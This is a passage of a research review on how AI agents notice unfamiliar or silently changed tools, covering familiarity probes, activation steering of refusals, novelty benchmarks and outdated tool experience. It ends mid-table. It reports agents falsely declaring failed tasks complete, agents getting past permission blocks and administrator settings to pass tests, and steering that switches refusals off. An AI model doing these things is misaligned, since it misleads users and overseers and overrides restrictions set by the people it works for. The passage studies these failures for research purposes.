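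*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tests whether probes do this for names. Its new dataset has the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, split into ten equal bands by how often people read their Polish Wikipedia pages. It also has 240 invented names that are plausible in Polish and about as long as the real ones. For each of twelve models, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the three most popular bands from the invented names, then used it to score the names in every band. The table shows the rank correlation between those scores and popularity among the real names, where 1 means the two orders match and 0 means they are unrelated. The last two columns cover only the largest model in each family.

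| Model family | Correlation with popularity | AUROC, real against invented | Refusals in 400 answers about invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik, built for Polish (4 models) | 0.351 to 0.567 | 0.934 | 0 |
| PLLuM, general models with further training on Polish (3) | 0.277 to 0.359 | 0.903 | 0 |
| Gemma-4, from Google (2) | 0.092 to 0.093 | 0.871 | 246 |
| Qwen3, from Alibaba (3) | −0.005 to 0.111 | 0.859 | 0 |

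Probes separated real from invented names in every family, but the scores rose clearly with popularity only in the two families trained heavily on Polish. Model size does not explain the difference, since the correlation between score and popularity is much higher in the smallest Bielik model than in the largest Qwen3 model. The best evidence that training is the cause is that further training on Polish text raised the correlation in two general models that the PLLuM developers started from, from 0.102 to 0.277 in one and from 0.193 to 0.359 in the other.

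Some of the separation may come from spelling. A classifier given only the letters of each name reached an AUROC of 0.786, so the invented names were partly recognisable as invented without any knowledge of Polish athletes or towns. The probes scored 0.07 to 0.15 higher.

The near absence of gradation in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 is the more worrying result for tools. Such a probe might flag a nonexistent command but miss an obscure one that the model has barely encountered. The obscure command is more dangerous because it will run.

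Models can also recognise a name well before they can reliably answer questions about it. In the earlier study, Brzezinka asked each model five times about each of 42 famous athletes. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's activations distinguished these athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but it did not answer correctly all five times for any of them. The 11-billion-parameter model answered correctly all five times for 19. The grading was strict and penalised answers cut short by a length limit, but under a more lenient standard the figures were still only 6 and 33.

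### From the signal to a refusal

Three of the four largest models, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, each gave 1,600 answers about real and invented names without declining once, whatever their activations contained. Brzezinka concludes that familiarity is separate from the policy that turns it into abstention, and that these three models have familiarity but not the policy.

Gemma-4 does have such a policy, and the experiment on it shows that the two can be connected. Brzezinka took 42 well-known athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Subtracting the average activations for the two unfamiliar groups from the average for the well-known group gave a direction, *d*, from unfamiliar to familiar. While Gemma-4-12B wrote its answers, the experimenter changed the activations *h* at one layer:

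*h* → *h* + α · rms(*h*) · *d*

Here rms(*h*) is the typical size of an activation, and α sets how hard to push, with negative values pushing towards unfamiliar. Without any push, the model refused for about 24% of the well-known athletes. At α = −24, it refused for all of them. For the obscure and invented athletes together, the refusal rate fell from 73% to zero at α = +8, and the model wrote fluent biographies of the invented ones. Pushes of the same size in random directions never produced a refusal, and strong ones reduced the output to nonsense.

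This is good evidence that changing the signal changes refusals, but weaker evidence that Gemma-4's refusals normally depend on it. Brzezinka applied the push to every word of the answer as well as to the question, and tested it on the same athletes used to find the direction. Refusals also cannot depend on familiarity alone. Gemma-4 refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities, which looks more like caution about biographies than a response to how familiar the subject is.

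A developer could train a model to declare unfamiliarity when the signal is weak. The harness could also read the signal and fetch documentation when it is weak, which would work even with a model that never declines. The steering result is a reason for caution about relying on the signal alone, because anyone who can alter the activations can switch abstention off.

### Checks after the answer or the call

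Brzezinka also compared the probe with four checks that run after the model answers. For each method, he ranked the questions from safest to riskiest, kept only the safest ones, and computed the share of wrong answers among them. He scored each method by averaging that share over every possible cut-off, so lower is better. The probe did worst, averaging 0.797 over the four models, while the later checks scored between 0.708 and 0.773. The best was semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

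Nearly all of that advantage came from Gemma-4, whose refusals the grader usually marked as correct. Averaged over the other three models, the probe scores 0.825, semantic entropy 0.817 and the remaining checks 0.862 to 0.895. So when none of the models refuses, the probe scores 0.07 below the best later check, but it needs only one pass through the question instead of five answers.

Although a check made after a chat answer comes late, an agent's harness can hold a finished tool call, examine it and still prevent the action. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, fitted probes to the last token of calls generated by 18 models on a standard set of function-calling tasks. Among the models accurate enough to analyse, most probes separated wrong calls from right ones with an AUROC above 0.80. They caught plausible but wrong argument values, which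 ordinary error logs may miss. Many also transferred to kinds of error absent from their training.

Comparing repeated calls can detect wrong calls more accurately than reading the model's activations. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier using activations was 73% to 86% accurate across three models. Asking the model for the same call three times and checking for agreement was about 94% or 95% accurate. On the Qwen model, though, this comparison missed more than half of the wrong calls because the model repeated the same mistake.

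That weakness is the main concern when an agent misunderstands a tool, because a confident false belief produces the same wrong call every time. Probes may miss such beliefs too. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether a model can reach the right answer. The probe separated uncertain errors from confident ones with AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.71. A simpler measure, how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first words, did better, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87.

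### Unfamiliar topics and difficult questions

A familiarity reading is useful only if it adds information to an estimate of the task's difficulty. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026), a study of French quiz questions, suggests that it would. The study tested 30 open-weight models on 8,640 multiple-choice questions covering 288 topics, each with beginner, confirmed and expert levels. Across all topics, average accuracy fell from 60% to 52% to 48% as difficulty increased.

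The researchers then gave five French speakers the same questions on the six topics where the models did worst, including French cheeses, the comedian Jean-Marie Bigard and the tennis player John McEnroe. The people did well on beginner questions and gradually worse on harder ones, while the models stayed near 25%, the score for guessing among four options, at every level. A harness that let agents proceed on "easy" questions would have gained nothing on these topics.

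The pattern is partly a result of how the topics were chosen. Mosolova and Seddah picked them because the models scored badly on them, and a score already close to chance can't fall much further. The comparison group was also very small, with only five colleagues. The study measured no activations and gave the models no way to abstain, so it cannot show whether they had any internal signal that they were guessing. But a further test supports the view that missing information was a large part of the problem. With a search tool, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 47% to 79% on the French questions, and Llama-3.1-8B from 51% to 63%.

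McEnroe is famous enough that a model can presumably recognise his name even when it can't answer a beginner's question about him. A probe that detects only recognition would have let the model answer.

### From names to tools

This problem is more acute with tools than with people. Anyone who reads `volumeDelete` can tell roughly what it does, and a model that has seen Railway's documentation may recognise it. But at PocketOS, the agent needed to know whether the backups would survive and which environment the volume served. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) identifies the same gap as a cause of errors, with agents confidently calling outdated tools because their understanding of a tool no longer matches what it does.

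Software names are also easy to assemble from familiar parts. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models went along with a request to use `dotenv-vault-lite`, a package that does not exist. The experiment did not examine activations. The models may have registered the name as new and answered anyway, as the Polish ones did, or the familiar parts may have made the whole name seem familiar. A developer would change the model's training in the first case and look for a better signal in the second.

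Probes are also limited because activations depend only on the model's weights and the text it has read. If a company changes what a command does on its server but leaves the tool definition alone, the agent's input and activations stay the same. They would also be the same for two customers' volumes that look identical in the prompt, even if only one holds live data. A probe might still show that the model lacks this information, but it cannot detect the change or identify the live volume. Probes are therefore more promising for tools that were missing from training than for tools that changed after it.

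Tool definitions also complicate the reading. The Polish questions gave a name with no description, whereas an agent's prompt normally describes every tool it may call. The last token can reflect everything before it, so a good description could rightly raise the familiarity score by supplying knowledge, but a long, uninformative one might raise it too. If the prompt describes forty tools, it is also unclear which one a score read at the last token would refer to. It might work better to take the reading at the end of the tool's name, after the model has written that name in a call.

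Existing probes on tools measure things other than familiarity. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) predicts whether a request needs a tool, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. When Llama-3.3-70B had to reason before acting, its tool-calling score dropped from 83.1% to 47.9%, yet the probe's AUROC stayed above 0.9. This gap between the probe and the model's behavior resembles the split between familiarity and refusal, and *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) studies it as the "knowing-doing gap". In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) read from the activations which tool a request calls for. Requests about equally close to two tools were more likely to end in a wrong call, and this closeness predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78. *Structured but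 Silent* (2026) reviews this research and lists probes for whether a tool is needed and for errors in choosing one, but none that separates known tools from unknown ones.

### An experiment that would settle it

The previous section's tests with and without documentation could be used to label each function as familiar or unfamiliar, provided the model always sees an ordinary tool definition. Excluding functions that the model fails on both with and without documentation removes most of the effect of difficulty from the comparison.

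The functions should come in four groups, so that familiarity with the name and familiarity with the behaviour can come apart.

| Function | Name | Behaviour | Score from a probe that reads only names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since training | Familiar | Familiar | High |
| Added after the training cutoff | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Low |
| Changed after the cutoff | Familiar | Unfamiliar | High, wrongly |
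| Old function under a made-up name | Unfamiliar | Familiar, from the description | Low, wrongly |

The researcher would fit the probe on the unchanged and newly added functions, whose names and behaviour are either both familiar or both new, and then test it on the changed and renamed ones. A probe that relied on names would rate the changed functions as more familiar than the renamed ones, giving an AUROC near 0. A probe that tracked knowledge of behaviour would reverse that ranking and give an AUROC near 1. With about 170 functions in each group, an AUROC of 0.8 would have a margin of error of about ±0.05.

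The test functions should come from libraries not used to train the probe, because the probe could otherwise learn the style of one library's names. A text-only classifier should run alongside the probe. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that such a classifier, given just the request, identified the right tool about as well as the model's activations did, so a good score can come from the wording alone. In another run, each function should appear with documentation for a different one. If the familiarity score still rises, the probe is responding to the presence of documentation, not to what the model has learned from it.

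Deployers would also need to refit such a probe whenever the model changes. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) found that fine-tuning three models on facts new to them made it harder for them to retrieve facts they had already learned. Training an agent on a company's own library could therefore impair its recall of other tools, and a probe fitted beforehand might not detect this.

The last step is to test whether the signal can change what an agent does. The researcher could push the activations towards "unfamiliar", as Brzezinka did with Gemma-4, and count how often the agent opens the documentation before calling the function. If the agent only refuses more often, it would be better to have the harness read the probe and fetch the documentation.

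## Testing whether agents notice a new environment

Profiles and probes miss unannounced changes and facts specific to one installation. An agent can learn about these only from what happens while it works. Researchers test how well agents do this by changing an environment without telling the agent and recording what it does next. The first large programme of such tests used games.

### SAIL-ON and its measures

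DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced the programme in February 2019 as the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), the programme's manager, Ted Senator, asked how a chess program would know that the board had grown mid-game, or that rooks could now move like bishops. He said such a program must recognise that the world has changed, characterise the change, adapt its response and update its model of the world.

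DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined novelty as a situation that violates an assumption about the environment, the agents in it or their interactions. DARPA asked for separate scores for identifying a change and for responding to it. It also objected that researchers had been testing their systems on novelty they had invented themselves, so in SAIL-ON one set of teams built the agents and another wrote the software that changed the games. Work began in November 2019, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020), and DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page now lists the programme as complete.

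*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), which describes a test built on the video game Angry Birds, gives the clearest account of the programme's measures. A trial is a series of normal tasks followed by a series of changed ones, and the agent reports when it believes the change has come. A trial counts as correctly detected if the agent reports nothing before the change and reports it afterwards. The detection delay is the number of changed tasks up to and including the one in which the agent reports, so the best possible delay is 1. This delay is averaged over the correctly detected trials.

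Suppose an agent uses a calendar tool to make ten bookings in each trial. At some point, the tool starts treating times as Greenwich time instead of the user's local time.

| Trial | First changed booking | Agent reports a change at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | Detected, delay 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | Detected, delay 1 |
| C | 7 | 3 and 8 | False alarm |
| D | 5 | Never | Missed |
| E | 3 | 8 | Detected, delay 6 |

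The agent correctly detects the change in three of the five trials, or 60%, with an average delay of (2 + 1 + 6) / 3 = 3 bookings. Trial C fails because the agent reported a change before it happened, even though it also reported after the real change. Across the five trials, there were 20 bookings before the change and one false report, so the false alarm rate is 5%.

Each of these figures can mislead without the others. If the agent had missed the change in trial E, its average delay would have improved from 3 to 1.5. A false alarm rate that looks low can still make a false alarm likely in a long trial. If the agent wrongly reports a fraction *f* of normal tasks, independently each time, its chance of raising no false alarms in *n* tasks is (1 − *f*)^*n*. That chance is 36% for 20 tasks at a 5% false alarm rate, and only 13% for 200 calls to familiar tools at a 1% rate.

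A delay of 1 is a perfect score in a game, but it may be too late for an agent with access to live data. In trial B, the agent may have noticed only after putting the meeting at the wrong hour. To follow a rule that requires a declaration before acting, an agent must notice the change before the first changed call takes effect, and these measures do not record whether it did.

### Monopoly with hidden rule changes

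Several SAIL-ON teams worked on Monopoly, which is easy to alter without making it unplayable. In *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021) built an agent that stores the rules and the board as a network of facts, such as the price of Baltic Avenue, and reports a change when its observations no longer match those facts. An independent team prepared altered versions of the game and kept the alterations secret. The agent detected 73.8% of them and raised no false alarms. Each detection took a single step. The reported average of 5.86 steps is higher because it includes the length of the games in which the agent missed the change. Its win rate did not always fall in those games, so some of the missed changes may not have mattered.

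*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent whose detection rate depended heavily on what had changed. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three opponents, and the evaluators introduced one change in one game and kept it for the rest of the trial. The agent won 76% of games before any change.

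| What changed | Detected (easy, medium, hard) | Games won after the change (easy, medium, hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes, such as rents or mortgage rates | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| Classes, such as a new type of property or action | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |
| Representation, such as the position or colour group of properties | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |

The agent's detection rate was a poor guide to how well it coped with a change. It won more often than before under the hard changes of representation, though it detected fewer than a third of them. Under the hard changes of class, it detected nearly half but won only 29% of its games.

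Both agents detected changes by comparing the game with an explicit list of expectations. The second agent's designers had it track rents, dice and similar values, many of which the simulator supplied as data. This probably explains its success with attributes. But nobody has listed everything a language model assumes about a common command, so a researcher must find an assumption before designing a test that violates it.

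### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

*When Successful Strategies Fail*, the September 2026 experiment with command-line tasks, does this with software called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection). In one task, the agent must count how many lines in some log files contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. In an ordinary run, the agent searches the files for each word, which works only if the text is stored in the usual encoding, UTF-8. AGNI converted the files to UTF-16, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so the same search finds nothing and reports no error.

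To produce such a change, AGNI has GPT-5.5 attempt the original task eight times and discards the task if every attempt fails. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions they relied on that the instruction does not guarantee. These may concern what the agent can observe, its tools, its permissions, or how the system responds. The model proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions, builds the altered environment, and writes a new reference solution. AGNI keeps the change only if the new solution works, the old one fails, and at least one of eight fresh attempts succeeds. Further checks confirm that the successful attempts dealt with the change and that no attempt involved cheating.

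This produced 345 pairs of original and changed tasks in three sets. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the changes 4 or 5 out of 5 for how plausibly they could arise in practice. Using one model to find, solve and judge the changes could favour that model, because any change it could never handle would have been dropped. But all seven models tested ran into the altered component in more than 90% of runs, so the changes were not specific to that model's way of solving the tasks.

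Each task has three versions: the original, the changed one, and a disclosed one, which adds to the changed version a statement of exactly what is different, without advice on what to do about it. If P is the share of runs that succeed,

adaptation gap = P(original) − P(changed)

recovery fraction = [P(disclosed) − P(changed)] / adaptation gap

An agent that solves 90% of the original tasks, 50% of the changed ones and 80% of the disclosed ones has a 40-point gap between original and changed tasks. Disclosure recovers 30 of those points, so the recovery fraction is 75%.

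The table gives results for the largest of the three sets, with 140 pairs and five runs per task. The last two columns are for the changed tasks. A retry means repeating an approach that already failed, or trying a superficial variant of it.

| Model | Original | Changed | Gap (points) | Runs with a retry | Runs that stopped right after a failed or partial step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 9.8% | 14% |
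| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 15.2% | 20% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 18.1% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17.4% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 27.8% | 21% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 40.7% | 16% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 28.1% | 31% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 | | |

On the other two sets, average success fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. Models' scores on the original tasks poorly predicted how well they did on the changed versions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 5 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the originals but 12 points lower on the changed versions. A deployer who picks a model by its score in a standard environment could therefore pick the worse one for an unusual installation.

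Letting models reason for longer often helped. GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high.

### From noticing to diagnosis

A GPT-5.5-based judge also read the runs on changed tasks step by step and marked how far each agent got. An agent *recognised* the change if it explicitly treated a result as unexpected. It *diagnosed* the change if it identified the altered condition well enough to explain the problem, and *revised* its approach if it got past the obstacle with a different method.

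| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed that something was wrong equally often. GPT-5.5 almost always went on to work out the cause, while Grok-4.20 noticed a problem but failed to diagnose it in about 25% of all runs. Grok-4.20's rate of finding a working method was another 8 points below its rate of diagnosis. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran with reasoning off. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran with reasoning off and had the smallest gap of any model.

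Both models had trouble noticing the change, though this did not explain the difference between them. GPT-5.5 failed to recognise the change in about 19% of runs and lost only 3 more percentage points after that, so most of its failures probably began with not noticing. As models get better at diagnosis, failures to notice are likely to make up a larger share of the failures that remain.

With the log files, an agent could notice a problem and still fail. In one run, GPT-5.5 found the zero counts suspicious, but it repeated the same kind of search and concluded that the words were absent. In another, the weaker GPT-5.4-mini also got zeros, but it looked at the raw bytes, recognised the encoding and counted correctly. Across all seven models, runs that changed method succeeded more often after a diagnosis than without one. The success rates were 96% with a diagnosis and 68% without for GPT-5.5,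 and 64% and 20% for Grok-4.20. Diagnosis may not have caused all of that difference, since some problems are easier both to diagnose and to fix.

Disclosing exactly what had changed to the agent recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. With an average gap of 30.7 points, a 71.7% recovery would be about 22 points. Most of the loss therefore came from missing information, which supports reading the gap as largely a measure of unfamiliarity. The rest remained even when the agent had that information, so it is closer to a measure of difficulty.

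These are still short tasks with a single change made before the run starts, so they do not test how an agent copes when its own earlier use of a tool has misled it. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) includes hidden rules that drift, and it found that current agents were limited both in exploring to learn the rules and in adapting when the rules changed.

### Training on changed environments

More practice in ordinary environments did not help agents keep more of their skill when the environment changed. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. Each version in the table was trained on either 8,000 tasks or none. The last column shows success on changed tasks divided by success on the originals, to account for low-scoring models having less success to lose.

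| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original | Changed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Half ordinary, half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| Half ordinary, half changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| The same pairs, with the model labelling each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

Training on changed tasks more than doubled success on new changed tasks without lowering success on ordinary ones. ECHO, a different method that also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print, reached 26.3% success on changed tasks after training only on ordinary tasks. It kept 38% of its ordinary-task success rate when the tasks changed, which suggests that learning to predict results helps an agent cope when those results don't appear.

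In the last row, the model had to label every action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. This resembles a declaration because the agent must state what it is doing before acting. Adding the labels to the instructions of an already trained model raised its success rate on changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%. Training with the labels from the start, with a reward based only on task success, raised it to 37.9%.

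Rewarding the labelled behaviour itself worked less well. One version gave the model extra credit when it followed a failure with a "diagnose" or "revise" label and then tried new fixes, and deducted credit for failed and repeated commands. The share of failures followed by such a label within two calls rose from 31.5% to 88.2%. But the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. The reward was based on labels and patterns of commands, with no way to check whether a diagnosis was correct. A developer who rewarded declarations of unfamiliarity without checking them could expect a similar result. Two other reward schemes raised success on changed tasks by less than one point.

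### Useful information that agents see and ignore

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with unexpected information when no obstacle gives them a reason to pay attention to it. They placed the complete solution to each task in the environment, usually as a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. They counted how often the solution appeared in the agent's output and how often the agent opened or ran it. The ranges in the table cover three models.

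| Test set | Solution appeared | Agent opened or ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (faults in real software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

In AppWorld, the help text described a command that returned the complete solution to the task. GPT-OSS-120B saw this description in 97.5% of runs but used the command in 0.5%.

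An agent might have good reasons to ignore a ready-made solution, such as suspecting a trap or preferring to do its own work. A judge model read what two of the agents wrote in the three turns after each time they saw a solution, and found no sign that either suspected a trap. In at most 5% of the runs where the agent ignored the solution, it said it preferred its own approach. In 50% to nearly 100% of these runs, depending on the model and test set, the agent did not mention the solution at all. Agents don't always write down their reasons, so some may have preferred their own approach without saying so. The experiment also tested whether agents pay attention to a helpful surprise, not whether they recognize an unfamiliar tool.

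It is still relevant to unfamiliar tools, because the most damaging cases are more like it than like a blocked command. At PocketOS, the deletion call ran into no obstacle that could have prompted the agent to read Railway's documentation. The 80% recognition rate in the AGNI experiment comes from tasks in which a wrong assumption made the agent's usual method fail, often with a visible error. That rate is probably too high for a command that runs without error but does something the agent did not expect.

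Engländer and colleagues also tried to make agents pay more attention. Telling GPT-OSS-120B at the start to reflect after every command had little effect. On Terminal-Bench, it used the solution in 30.6% of runs, compared with 29.3% when told only to explore first. Telling it to investigate every file it found raised the figure to 37.1%. When the researchers also asked it, at the moment the solution appeared, whether anything it had observed could be relevant, the figure rose to 53.3%. The timing seems to matter, but the researchers could time the question only because they had planted the file, and a harness has no such advance information about which line of output is important.

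More tools made agents less attentive. GPT-OSS-120B solved more SWE-Bench tasks when it had a dedicated file editor as well as the command line, but it used the planted solution in 11.3% of runs, compared with 17.4% with the command line alone. Three attempts to train attentiveness by having the model imitate suitable runs failed. The AGNI training may have done better because its agents could not earn the reward on a changed task without dealing with the change.

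### What a declaration would add

A statement such as "Something here is not as I expected" corresponds to the recognised stage. Grok-4.20 reached this stage as often as GPT-5.5 but solved fewer than half as many changed tasks, so requiring an agent to make such a statement would probably do little for its own performance. The statement could still help if someone who knows the environment, such as its owner, answers it. This might be useful in runs where the agent recognised a change without diagnosing it, which made up about 25% of runs for Grok-4.20 and about 2% for GPT-5.5.

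The 71.7% recovered by disclosure measures the benefit of an accurate statement that the researchers wrote and gave the agent before it started, not the benefit of a declaration by the agent. An agent's own declaration can contain only what the agent has worked out, which may be wrong. In one AGNI task, the agent had to repair Python's package installer, which a hidden setting had stopped from searching for packages. A GPT-OSS-120B run blamed the Python version without checking and finished with the installer still broken. A declaration from that run would have named the Python version as the problem and misled its reader. Measuring the benefit of a declaration would require two more versions of each changed task, one that warns the agent only that something is different and one that makes it write its own declaration before it continues.

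The same task shows why an agent that copes well alone may still need to declare what it found. Another run discovered the setting, deleted it and passed. AGNI counts that as successful adaptation, but in a company an administrator may have added the setting to stop people installing unapproved packages. In a different task, the system blocked a launch command with the message "Operation not permitted", and the successful agent started the server another way. The AGNI researchers note that their tests do not establish that an agent's behaviour is safe. An agent that had stopped to ask in either task would have failed, because every changed task has a solution that the agent can reach alone. Testing whether agents stop at the right time requires pairs of task versions, with one in which the agent should hold back. SAIL-ON's designers allowed for this in a military scenario, where an agent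 earned half a point if it detected a change and understood it only well enough to justify aborting the mission, according to *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023).

The PocketOS agent also met an obstacle and worked around it. If it had declared its unfamiliarity at that point, the decision would have gone to someone who knew whether the obstacle was a fault or a deliberate restriction.

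## Catching tools that have changed since the agent last used them

In most of the AGNI tasks, the agent's usual method visibly stopped working. But a tool can also change while the old call still appears to work. This is the hardest case for a declaration rule, because an agent that has used the tool successfully before sees no reason to declare unfamiliarity.

Such changes are common. Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which programs called MCP servers send tool definitions to the harness and run the calls. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

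Services also often accept faulty requests without returning an error. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent deliberately faulty requests to live commercial services. When the tool definition gave a rule in a form that software can check, such as a list of allowed values, all 111 faulty requests produced an error. When the rule appeared only in a descriptive sentence, 44 of 61 faulty requests failed silently. In a smaller test, four of five operations ignored a field that their definition did not list. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform relayed the requests, though the silent failures arose in other vendors' services.

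### Agents with outdated experience

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, measured how an agent's experience with a tool affects it after the tool silently changes. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. An agent completed a task, such as scheduling an event, and then got a second task of the same kind in the same conversation. Its experience was valid if both tasks used the same version, and out of date if the researchers switched versions in between. Other agents did only the second task, so they had no experience. Every agent could search the current documentation, and the services gave outdated requests the same acceptance message as correct ones.

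In one run, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scheduled an event and correctly put the participants in a field called `attendees`. The calendar then renamed the field to `guests`. When the agent was next asked to schedule a "Security Review" with Grace and Erin, it used `attendees` again, even though the tool definition it received listed `guests`. The calendar accepted the call but ignored the unknown field, so it stored the event without participants. The agent told the user that the event was scheduled. Without the earlier task, the same model used `guests` and succeeded.

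The table gives success on the final task, averaged over six models.

| What the agent could find out | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete documentation: the range of a number but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete documentation, new field or value listed only there | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete documentation, new field or value also in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
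| Complete documentation, a number with a new meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

With incomplete documentation, an agent might know that a priority is a number from 1 to 4 but not whether 1 or 4 is the highest. Agents without experience had to guess. They succeeded in every run where January was month 1, but in only 40% of those where it was month 0. Agents with experience had learned the meaning from the earlier request, so they succeeded every time before the change but less often than agents without experience after it. Agents without experience nearly always succeeded when the documentation was complete, so the tasks themselves were not difficult.

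Agents with experience, whether valid or outdated, had largely stopped checking the documentation. They searched it before their first write in at most 6% of runs. Agents without experience did so in every run when only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs when a number had a new meaning. When the documentation was complete, agents with outdated experience reported that the task was done at the end of 347 of their 348 failed runs. When it was incomplete, they did so in 92% of failed runs.

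The agents' written reasoning would have done little to help a declaration rule catch changed tools. Among runs with some written reasoning before the first write, a harness that treated a plan to check the documentation as a declaration would have correctly flagged 9% of those with outdated experience and wrongly flagged 6% of those with valid experience. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that `duration_minutes` was missing from the current definition but used it anyway because the tool had accepted it before. Nobody had asked these agents to declare anything, so asking them directly might work better.

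Success with outdated experience fell further with more practice, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. The researchers also tested other ways of storing the experience, using final tasks that depended on information from the earlier one. Compared with valid experience, outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when it stayed in the conversation, 30 when the agent had saved a reusable script, 27 with a memory file and 20 with retrieved notes. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, found a similar pattern in a simulated shop. Records from earlier versions usually reduced tool calls but often lowered success too, though DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with them.

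These services were small and artificial, with one change at a time, and the agents ran in a minimal loop with no built-in checking step. The models differed greatly. With complete documentation and current definitions, Qwen3.8-Flash read the stored result after every write and always recovered, while MiniMax-M3 never did so and succeeded in 5% of runs. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how any particular agent will perform, but they show that a correct memory can do more harm than no memory.

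### Changed tools without outdated experience

A changed tool usually causes much less trouble for an agent that never used the old version. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested interface drift, which they define as changes to the text of tool definitions that leave the tools' behaviour the same. On 300 tasks, renaming and reordering fields lowered the accuracy of the small model Qwen3.5-9B by only 0.7 percentage points, and altering descriptions, including by adding outdated examples, lowered it by 1.3. Adding a similar-looking tool to the list lowered it by 4.7. In Experience Rot, by contrast, renaming a field lowered success from 99% to 49% when the agent had used the old name, even though the definition showed the new one.

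*MCPEvol-Bench* also tests agents that have not used the tools before. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote 123 real MCP servers in up to five rounds, and twelve models attempted the same 201 tasks on the original and rewritten versions. A judge model scored how well they fulfilled each task, from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 (13.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18 (14.4%), but Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding tools lowered scores the most and removing them lowered scores very little, so part of the decline probably comes from the difficulty of choosing from a longer list.

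The same study also tested the models on real past versions of 50 servers. All three scored 4% to 12% lower on these than on the current versions. Real updates therefore do not necessarily make tools harder to use, and an agent using the newest version for the first time may do better than one that remembers the previous version.

### Announcements, documentation and reading back

Xu and colleagues tested several ways to help agents with outdated experience. In the table, the system prompt is the standing text a model receives before any request, and a model call is one turn of the agent's loop.

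| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
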